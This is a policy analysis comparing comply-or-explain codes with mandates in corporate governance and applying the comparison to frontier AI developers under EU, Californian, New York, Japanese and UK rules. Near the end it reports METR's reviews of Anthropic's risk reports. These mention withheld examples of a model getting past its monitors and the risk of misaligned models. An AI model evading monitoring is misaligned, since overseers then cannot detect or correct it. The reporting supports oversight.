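|---|---|---|
| All countries | +0.097 | +0.060, not significant |
| Stronger rule of law | +0.072 | −0.120, not significant |
| Weaker rule of law | +0.155 | +0.137 |

Codes and mandates did about equally well where the rule of law was weaker, so nearly all of the codes' advantage came from countries with stronger legal systems. Fauver and colleagues suggest that companies there already had reasonable boards, so a uniform rule added costs, while a code let them skip the provisions that would have cost too much.

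American evidence fits that explanation. Bowen and Taillard studied the board independence rules that US exchanges introduced after 2002. Some companies had to replace directors to comply, while others could reclassify the directors they had. Those that replaced directors did worse afterwards, with higher overheads and lower labour productivity, apparently because they lost people who knew the business. But these rules covered whole boards, whereas a rule that covers only the audit committee lets a company keep a knowledgeable insider elsewhere on the board.

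The gap between codes and mandates in the working paper is also less certain than it looks. The overall difference is 0.037, smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so chance could easily have produced it. The result is significant for codes and insignificant for mandates, but that does not by itself show that the two differ.

Classifying countries is another problem, because most use both methods. The researchers classed Australia's main reform in 2004, which combined an auditing statute with a stock exchange code, as comply or explain, but they classed Italy's main reform in 2006, which also combined a law with a code, as regulation. They also classed Canada's reform as regulation, although another study had treated it as comply or explain. They report that reclassifying Canada made no difference to their results, but a single label for each country still obscures the mix of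 methods shown in the first table.

The mandate group also depends heavily on the United States and Japan, which supply about 60% of its observations. The Japanese reform studied is a 2002 change to company law, because the data end before Japan adopted its Corporate Governance Code.

Finally, governments chose which method to use. According to a summary by HKUST (2018), the university of two of the researchers, codes generally appeared in countries where reform was more necessary. This is not obvious, since the countries with codes include Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. If it is true, part of the larger gain under codes may have come from those countries having more room to improve, and a mandate might have produced it too.

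### The problem with reforms in different years

The 41 countries reformed in different years, and Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) explain in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* how this can make results misleading. The standard calculation compares countries that reform later with countries that have already reformed, which may still be changing because of their own reform. Researchers used to regard the different dates as a strength, because a single event such as a stock market boom was unlikely to explain results spread over a decade.

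Suppose a reform adds 0.1 to q every year, and q would otherwise stay at 1.50. Country A reforms at the start of 2002 and country B at the start of 2006.

| | Average q, 2002–2005 | Average q, 2006–2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.75 | 2.05 | +0.30 |
| Country B | 1.50 | 1.65 | +0.15 |

The reform helped both countries, but using A as the comparison for B means subtracting 0.30 from 0.15, which wrongly suggests that the reform reduced value in B by 0.15. The standard estimate averages faulty comparisons like this one with sound ones, such as A against B before 2006. The error disappears if a reform has the same immediate effect everywhere and that effect then stays constant, but few reforms of company boards are likely to work that way.

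The 41-country data are especially prone to this problem. Every country had carried out its main reform by 2007, so the last five years of data include no unreformed country for comparison.

Baker and colleagues obtained the original data and re-estimated the average effect with two newer methods, which compare companies in countries that have reformed only with companies in countries that have not yet done so. One method, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, estimates the effect separately for each group of countries that reformed in the same year and then averages the results. The other, stacked regression, builds a separate dataset around each reform year and analyses them together. They applied both methods to each country's main reform and then to its first one. In the UK, the main reform was the Combined Code of 1998 and the first was the Cadbury Report.

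| | Standard method | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Stacked regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reform | +0.110 | +0.062, not significant | +0.063, not significant |
| First reform | +0.136 | +0.116, not significant | +0.166, significant |

Only one of the four new estimates is statistically significant, and it could reflect an ordinary recovery rather than a benefit of the reforms. Company values in the reforming countries were unusually low three years before the first reform and were already rising by the time it arrived, as they would be if governments tend to reform after a slump.

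The other three estimates are all positive but imprecise, so they do not show that reforms had no effect. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate for main reforms is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.20 to a rise of about 0.33, a range that includes the original result. Baker and colleagues conclude only that the gains are "not as robust as initially believed".

The original researchers disagreed strongly in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021), their reply to a 2021 draft of the critique. They blamed the weak results on selective changes to their data and models, which they said had left the tests with too little power to detect an effect. When they ran their own tests with the newer methods, the gains remained significant. Their new sample added Ivory Coast, Venezuela and Vietnam, which had never reformed. These countries provide a permanent comparison group, but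 Venezuelan share prices are a doubtful guide to how companies in Germany or Canada would have fared without reform.

Neither side's argument settles whether codes work better than mandates. Baker and colleagues re-estimated only the average effect of all reforms, not the separate effects of codes and mandates. The original separate estimates use the same standard method, with about half as many countries in each group, so they call for at least as much caution as the average.

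### Later studies and other outcomes

Han, Kim and Park (2025), in *Real Effects of Board Reforms*, used a method designed to avoid the timing problem. They found that companies raised more outside finance and invested more after board reforms, and that codes rather than mandates drove the increase in finance. This is the best support so far for the original finding, although it concerns a different outcome. They also found that reforms worked better where investor protection and law enforcement were strong, whereas the 2015 working paper had found the largest gains where institutions were weak.

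Dong, Marcato and Zheng (2026), in *Worldwide board reforms and cross-border M&A flows*, examined mergers and acquisitions between 152 countries. The value of deals rose by about a third after a board reform in the buyer's country and by 28% after one in the target's country. Their main estimates do not distinguish codes from mandates. They also took many of their reform dates from Fauver and colleagues, so any errors in those dates may carry over.

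Mandates did better than codes on some other outcomes. According to *Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World*, companies' environmental and social performance improved after governance reforms, and tended to improve more under mandates than under codes. *Corporate governance and labor investment efficiency*, which covers 41 countries, reports that mandates did more to reduce inefficient hiring and firing.

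The result closest to an audit committee's own work is mixed. *Board reforms and earnings management* covers 7,569 companies in 19 countries and examines two ways to reach a profit target. A company can adjust its estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or cut real spending, for instance on research. Reforms reduced the first practice but increased the second, and mandates had both effects. A stricter audit committee may therefore make a company's accounts more accurate while the company harms its long-term prospects by cutting spending.

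Research on women on boards suggests that whether mandates or codes work better depends on the outcome measured. In *Board Gender Diversity Reforms Around the World*, mandates were effective at getting women onto boards but often led to token appointments, while codes did more for innovation. The same could be true of audit committees.

### Outside directors and company value in Japan

Japan's 2015 Code allows a closer test because it recommended at least two outside directors when many Japanese companies had none. *Corporate Governance Compliance and Herding* (Orihara and Eshraghi, 2022) followed 2,392 listed companies from 2010 to 2017. Outside directors' average share of board seats doubled from 14% in 2013 to 28% in 2017.

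Successful companies may find it easier to recruit outside directors, so simply comparing companies that have many with those that have few would be misleading. Orihara and Eshraghi therefore first estimated how much the Code had increased each company's share of outside directors, using the fact that only companies with fewer than two needed to appoint more. They then tested whether q changed with that estimated increase alone.

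A 20% increase in outside directors' share of the board (they appear to mean 20 percentage points) reduced q by 0.1. They contrast this with the 0.2 rise they attribute to comply-or-explain reforms in the 41-country study. The losses were larger at companies that were small, spent heavily on research, or had few foreign shareholders.

A shortage of suitable people may explain part of the loss, since thousands of companies were looking for outside directors at the same time. The proportion of companies with another company's current chief executive on the board hardly changed, while more companies appointed former chief executives and people who already held other directorships. Companies that recruited a current chief executive as a director showed no significant loss of value.

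Companies also seem to have copied one another. The recommendation applied only to the Tokyo exchange's two main sections, but companies outside those sections followed it too.

| Companies with at least two outside directors | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First section | 34% | 95% |
| Second section | 17% | 82% |
| Markets where the recommendation did not apply | 19% | 57% |

Companies appointed more outside directors when more of their industry had met the recommendation the year before. Both this link and the loss of value were stronger at companies outside the recommendation's scope. Orihara and Eshraghi conclude that companies imitated industry leaders to protect their reputations. If so, the option to explain instead of complying did little for the companies that most needed it, since many of them could have kept their old boards without explaining anything.

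A new board form may also help explain the spread. By 2017, 24% of the sample had switched to a supervisory committee, which lets a company meet the recommendation by moving its outside kansayaku onto the board. The law that introduced this form also required large companies without an outside director to explain why they had none.

The estimated loss has a similar weakness. Companies with few outside directors probably had to make other changes under the Code too, and the calculation attributes the cost of those changes to the new directors.

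Yasu (2019), in *Equity Market Reactions to Japan's First Corporate Governance Code*, found a more favourable result. She measured how the share prices of 3,007 companies moved when the government announced steps towards the Code and when each company published its first report under it. The net effect was a gain of 0.02%, or ¥20 million for a company worth ¥100 billion.

That is statistically significant but tiny, and the Code may not have caused it. The economic plan that announced it also covered pension fund investment and support for new businesses. Shares also rose at companies that were exempt from 68 of the Code's 73 principles. Yasu interprets this as a spillover, but investors could equally have been responding to the rest of the plan.

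The two Japanese studies can both be right. Investors may have welcomed the Code as a whole, even if the directors companies appointed to satisfy it turned out to be poor choices. Yasu also found that share prices tended to fall when companies reported departures from certain principles. A board that noticed this had a financial reason to appoint a mediocre outsider instead of publishing a good explanation.

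### What share value leaves out

Tobin's q is an especially awkward measure of audit committees because it depends on share prices, which depend partly on the company's accounts. False profits usually raise a company's share price until someone exposes them. If a weak audit committee misses them, the company may look more valuable for years, and the committee will look effective in any study that ends before they come to light. A strict committee that makes management report a loss may lower q at once.

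Even an accurate share price measures only what shareholders expect to gain. It includes harm to suppliers, employees or the public only so far as investors expect the company to pay for it, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If a company saves money by polluting a river and never has to pay for the damage, its q goes up. The finding that mandates did more for environmental and social performance therefore matters at least as much to people outside the company, including those a frontier AI developer might harm, as the finding that codes did more for shareholders.

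Averages also give little information about rare disasters. Suppose a mandate would prevent one collapse like Carillion's among 1,000 equally large companies but cost each of the others 0.1% of its value. If the collapse would have wiped out the company's entire value, the gain and the cost would almost cancel out for a shareholder who owned all 1,000. That calculation leaves out the harm to unpaid suppliers, employees who lost their jobs and patients waiting for an unfinished hospital.

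## Duties, codes and explanations in current rules for frontier AI developers

The EU, California, New York and Japan have adopted rules for AI developers since 2024. These rules combine features of mandates and comply-or-explain codes in ways that company law rarely does. Only the EU's rules mention a board committee, and they don't require developers to have one.

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, shows how they differ. It is based in San Francisco, earns $2 billion a year and offers its models worldwide. Its chief executive and head of research decide together whether a new model is safe to release. The board has no safety committee and hears about each decision afterwards.

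### The EU: follow the Code or satisfy the Commission another way

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires them to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Tarn's models are well above that threshold.

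These duties are brief and don't specify how much testing is enough. Technical standards would normally fill in the detail, but the think tank interface points out that standards bodies can take years. The European Commission instead appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. The drafting took eleven months, and the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led work on the safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool and describe the chapter as one way to comply with the duties on systemic risk.

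Articles 53 and 55 both let a developer rely on an approved code to show that it complies. A developer that does not adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", as AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of both articles.

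This resembles comply or explain, but departing from the EU Code is much harder. A company that gives a weak reason for departing from the British Code breaks no rule, while a developer that does not follow the EU Code has to show that what it does instead satisfies the Act. For example, a London-listed company could lawfully explain in its annual report that it is young and has not yet set up a process for assessing risk, but a developer that gave this explanation under the Act would be admitting a breach.

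The closest parallel in company law is the SEC's exemption for boards of auditors such as Kurohama's. But the SEC wrote its six conditions in advance, while the Commission has to judge each developer's alternative. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that developers outside the Code compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns them to expect more requests for information. The Code can therefore become the benchmark even for companies that refuse to sign it, and interface describes it as more or less a manual for compliance.

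A developer also explains itself to the Commission, which can demand evidence, rather than to investors. Boilerplate is therefore less likely to be accepted, but outsiders may never see what the developer wrote or why the Commission accepted it.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by other adequate means. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the list, but the Act binds them too if they offer their models in the EU.

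### What the Code says about boards

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among those who manage it, those who monitor how it is managed, and those who give assurance that the whole process is adequate. The board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, oversees their work.

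The Code then describes an arrangement it presumes is adequate. A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees systemic risk, although a smaller company may give the job mainly to one board member. A senior executive monitors the risk and does not also run research or product development. An internal audit function or something similar provides the assurance.

If Tarn signed the Code, its present arrangement would fall short because the two people who decide whether a model is safe are also responsible for building and selling it, and nobody above them oversees the decision. A committee would be the easiest way to comply, but Tarn could comply without one, perhaps by having its full board oversee the decision. It would then lose the presumption and might have to persuade the Commission that a full board with many other things to discuss was enough.

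The separation between monitoring and research deals with a weakness like the one at Toshiba, whose former finance director chaired the audit committee. The Code is much looser than company law on the committee's own independence. It has no equivalent of the SEC's fee test, so Halden's consultant could sit on Tarn's risk committee while advising Tarn for a fee.

Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Someone who wants to know which directors oversee safety at Tarn may therefore find no published answer.

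The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the powers described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under a code when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

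### California and New York: publish a framework and follow it

California requires developers to publish far more than the EU does, but lets them design their own governance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold.

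The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches subjects such as the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, its use of outside evaluators and its security. It must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure the developer carries out the rest.

The law does not say what those practices should be. Brookings counts internal governance systems among the things that developers have to produce, which is right as far as it goes, but a system can be very thin. Tarn could write:

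> Our chief executive and head of research review the results of all safety tests and decide together whether to release a model. They inform the board of their decision.

That describes Tarn's governance, and SB 53 does not require a committee, an independent director or a reason for having neither. This is close to the "apply and explain" approach that the Institute of Directors' article proposed for British companies, except that California has no agreed principles for developers to apply. A reader of Tarn's framework therefore has to know already what good oversight looks like, whereas an investor in London can compare Halden with Provision 24.

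California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a framework, fails to follow the one it published, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. This makes a developer's own promises binding, and it addresses the false claims of compliance that researchers studying company codes found hard to detect.

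This gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. If Tarn's framework says that an independent committee approves every release, Tarn breaks the law if it releases even one model without asking the committee. The same release would be lawful if the framework had promised only to inform the board. Tarn can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. This is a small comply-or-explain rule for companies that depart from their own earlier commitments, though nobody has to assess whether the justification is good.

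SB 53's rules on complaints are the part of the law closest to an audit committee's work. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for employees who work on catastrophic risk, and must share the disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing does not receive that disclosure. Tarn's directors would therefore hear regularly about employees' safety concerns even without a committee. The SEC's rule goes further by making an independent committee responsible for the complaints procedure.

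Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the regime "foundational but limited". The principles come from a framework for the whole life of an AI system, so a law mainly about disclosure was unlikely to score well.

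New York's original bill was slightly stricter. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required developers to designate senior people responsible for compliance, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

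New York's amended act follows California's in requiring a framework that describes internal governance. Developers no longer have to put a specified kind of person in charge, but must describe whatever arrangement they have. Among the remaining differences between the two laws, New York requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Davis Polk, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither law requires a board committee.

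### Proposals in Congress

The federal government may yet remove these state duties. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) reports that an executive order by President Donald Trump directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment matters for any comply-or-explain rule because it limits when a government may make companies publish statements.

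Congress does not appear to have passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. One bill still before it is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. Companies would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme to deploy an advanced model, with no option to explain why they had not done so instead. Penalties would be at least $1 million a day.

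In October 2026, Politico published a much lighter draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that outside evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

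These provisions cover outside tests and the government's power to stop a model, but not who oversees safety inside the company. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding its own governance clause, Tarn would no longer have to publish anything in the United States about how its board deals with safety.

### Japan: comply or explain without a duty to do either

Japan has explicitly applied comply or explain to AI. On 25 August 2026, its government adopted a code on generative AI and intellectual property, which Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* describes as not legally binding. The code, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (Cabinet Office, 2026), takes its comply-or-explain method from codes for institutional investors. The opening of the Cabinet Office's earlier draft also cited the EU AI Act as a model,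 but the adopted opening leaves it out.

The code has three principles:

- Companies should publish an outline of their models, their training data, the programs that collect this data from the web, and their measures to protect intellectual property.
- If a rights holder is taking legal action or preparing to, companies should answer when asked whether particular web addresses were in the training data.
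- If users notice that something they generated resembles another person's work, they should get a similar answer.

Nothing in the code deals with catastrophic risk or boards. The closest it comes is asking companies to make clear who is responsible for decisions about their AI systems and who is responsible for protecting intellectual property. In the government's sample disclosures, *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples*, an imaginary company names its chief AI officer as responsible for AI decisions and sets up a department to protect intellectual property.

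Japan's AI code covers foreign developers if people in Japan can use their services, so it covers Tarn. But Tarn can ignore it because, unlike the Corporate Governance Code, it has no listing rule behind it. The government merely expects developers who accept the code's spirit to act on it. The code lacks the duty to disclose, which was the part of the Cadbury Committee's design that had force.

A company that accepts the code publishes what it does under each principle and its reasons for any it does not implement, notifies the Cabinet Office, and reviews the disclosure every year. According to the official filing form, officials confirm that the company is in business and that its web page carries the disclosure. They do not check the disclosure against the code or answer questions about it from anyone else.

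On paper, the code is stricter than most company codes about what counts as an explanation. A company that has no process for answering requests should say when it expects to have one, which rules out the "under consideration" that Japanese listed companies repeated for years. A company that points to its terms of service has to explain why it wrote them that way. But a company can still explain itself by giving grounds for saying that an answer is technically impossible.

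Akinai (2026) reports in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社* that five companies filed on the first day, 26 October 2026: ABEJA, Google, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not file that day, though they may have since.

Google followed the first principle and explained why it departed from the other two. It argued that a model is not a database and does not store the web addresses of its training data, that no system exists for reliably telling outsiders whether a particular address was used, and that answering could expose trade secrets or security information. Any developer of large models could give the first reason, and it does not quite address the principle, which concerns what was in the training data rather than what the finished model contains. The second reason is more relevant, but as Akinai notes, Google did not say when it might have such a system. The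 code may not require a date if the obstacle is technical.

ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said that it does not hold the addresses from which its training data came. The answer is short but checkable. SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, agreed to answer requests within limits it considers reasonable and published a policy for doing so. In this small sample, the code produced one usable promise and two refusals that a rights holder can at least dispute.

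The government's own sample explanation is less encouraging, because it is in effect boilerplate that any developer with a licensed model could use unchanged. In it, a company declines to name the firm from which it licensed a model, because of a confidentiality agreement and because the information is central to its business.

Users and rights holders are supposed to judge these explanations. They generally cannot vote against a developer's directors, but the code notes that they can ask a court to order the company to produce documents. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, which drew 2,161 comments, some respondents wanted the code to be compulsory from the start. One proposed that the government begin work on legislation if a certain number of companies did not follow it.

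### The UK: promises and proposals

The UK invented comply or explain but has not applied it to frontier AI. British law does not require developers to publish a safety framework or to have a committee. The government's AI Security Institute tests models but depends on developers' cooperation.

The UK has relied mainly on voluntary promises. At a summit it co-hosted with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, maintain internal governance for carrying them out, and assign roles and resources to the work. A company that breaks these promises faces criticism but no penalty, and it does not have to explain why it broke them.

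A parliamentary committee called in September 2026 for a dedicated AI bill. In December, Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. He wants to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Nothing in the compact would bind Tarn today.

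| | Binding duty on Tarn? | What Tarn must disclose about internal governance | Board committee | Who judges Tarn's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Its division of responsibility for risk, to the Commission, if it signs the Code | The Code presumes that one is adequate but allows alternatives | The Commission |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Yes | Its governance practices, in a public framework | Not required | Nobody judges their quality; attorneys general enforce the duties |
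| Japan | No | If it accepts the code, who is responsible for decisions about its AI systems and for intellectual property, or why it does not say | Not mentioned | Users and rights holders |
| UK | No | Nothing by law | Not required | Nobody |

### How informative the published documents are

Researchers have scored AI developers' public documents much as others scored companies' explanations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each promise and looked for public evidence that each company had kept it.

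OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

The study measured what outsiders could verify, and they could verify almost nothing about companies' promises to protect their model weights. A company that scored zero may have had good security and published nothing about it. That is understandable, because publishing more detail would help the public but, past a certain point, would also help attackers. By contrast, a company without an independent audit committee member can explain why without making its accounts any less safe.

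*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 safety frameworks, the kind of document that SB 53 now requires, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall was in practices that some competitor already followed.

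Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would accept or said at what level of capability it would pause development. These gaps make it harder to enforce a law that holds developers to their own frameworks. If Tarn promises to pause when risks become "unacceptable" but never defines the word, the attorney general will find it hard to show that Tarn broke the promise.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have records of many pumps, and nobody has comparable records for frontier models. A company might reasonably decline to publish a number it could not defend. Under a comply-or-explain code, it would be expected to say so, whereas it can leave the subject out of a framework.

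Transparency can also decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave developers an average score of about 40 out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, down from 58 the year before. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies. As with the FRC's yearly counts, part of the change comes from what the researchers were measuring.

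### What an outside reviewer saw

All these scores are based on public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, has sometimes seen the material that developers leave out of them.

In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version dated 11 February and then a revised one on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and explained how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised text.

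The same spring, METR carried out a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a short statement on redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers could therefore learn, without seeing the withheld information, that it generally would not have changed those conclusions.

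METR's next major review of Anthropic, published on 20 October, was less reassuring. It examined Anthropic's argument, made in a 186-page risk report in August 2026, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. This makes the conclusion much less reassuring, because limited capability stops protecting anyone once the company trains a more capable model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

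METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since an account of how a model got past its monitors might help someone repeat it. But a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated how good the monitoring was, and could not have known this without METR. METR could publish its disagreement, but it could not make Anthropic change the report or the monitoring.

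## Which model suits a frontier AI developer that works in many countries

An outside reviewer such as METR cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. Lawmakers could require every frontier AI developer to give a board committee independent of management the power to stop a release, or they could recommend such a committee and ask developers without one to explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body outside management, in very different ways.

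### What the leading developers have now

OpenAI comes closest to having a release committee. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit controls the company, and the nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds.

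The committee's powers have an unusual legal basis. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its restructuring in 2025. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the terms Delaware obtained in return for not objecting. Under those terms, the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the directors' papers. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

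OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). It provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

The conditions are much stricter for the safety committee's chair than for its other members. The company's audit and risk committee must consist solely of independent directors, but the memorandum does not require this of the safety committee. Within a year, the nonprofit needed at least two directors who were not also on the company's board. The chair counts as one of the two, and the other does not have to sit on the safety committee. So most of the committee's members could be directors of the company whose releases they review.

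Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This decision is evidence against Weissman's view only if the committee made it, and executives could have done so without the committee. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how companies make such choices.

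Former OpenAI safety staff have also complained to the safety committee. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press. The SEC requires audit committees to set up a confidential channel for complaints about the accounts, but neither attorney general's conditions require the safety committee to have a confidential complaints channel.

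According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of management and investors. They hold no shares and choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

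A vacancy can leave Anthropic's trust without a board majority. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats shortly before the company listed its shares, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four was empty, so the trust had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, and the chief executive could break a tie. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

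Anthropic filed on 26 October to list on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its shares were trading by 20 November. Because the founders hold most of the general votes, Nasdaq's rules treat it as a "controlled company", which does not need a board with an independent majority but still needs an independent audit committee.

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have traded on Nasdaq for years, so they need independent audit committees too. The listing rules don't give those committees a say over AI models. OpenAI has filed confidential paperwork to list, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but does not appear to have listed by early December. When OpenAI filed in June, Dina expected SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, to list that week (*OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race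 to list*, 2026).

| Developer | Listed by early December 2026? | Body outside management | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, but it has filed | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit | Can halt them |
| Anthropic | Yes | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Audit committee | None under the listing rules |

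### Three designs

Under a uniform mandate, every developer above a certain size would need a committee of directors who have no job at the company and take no fees from it. The developer could not release a powerful new model without the committee's approval.

Audit committees exist because people who gain from a decision should not make it alone, and the case for a mandate starts from the same principle. Competition strengthens the case. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), asks whether developers under pressure will "start to rethink some of those guardrails". A mandate would put the same restraint on every competitor it covers and stop a board from abolishing a committee that had become inconvenient.

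Alternatively, a code could recommend the same committee but let a developer do without it if it convinced a regulator that its own arrangement worked as well. OpenAI and Anthropic chose such different structures that a legislature could easily write a rule that fits neither. If lawmakers copied the SEC's requirement that every audit committee member sit on the company's board, OpenAI could not comply, because its agreement with Delaware keeps the safety committee's chair off that board. Under the code, OpenAI could explain the difference to a regulator with the power to reject its explanation. No authority had that power when Wirecard attributed its lack of an audit committee to having only five board members.

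The third design combines a legal minimum with a code. The law would set a few requirements that developers must meet rather than explain, such as having a body without executives that sees the test results before a release and can stop the release. A code would recommend the body's size, expertise and terms of office, and developers would explain any departures. Regulators would also accept a foreign body that met the minimum, much as the SEC accepts Japan's kansayaku.

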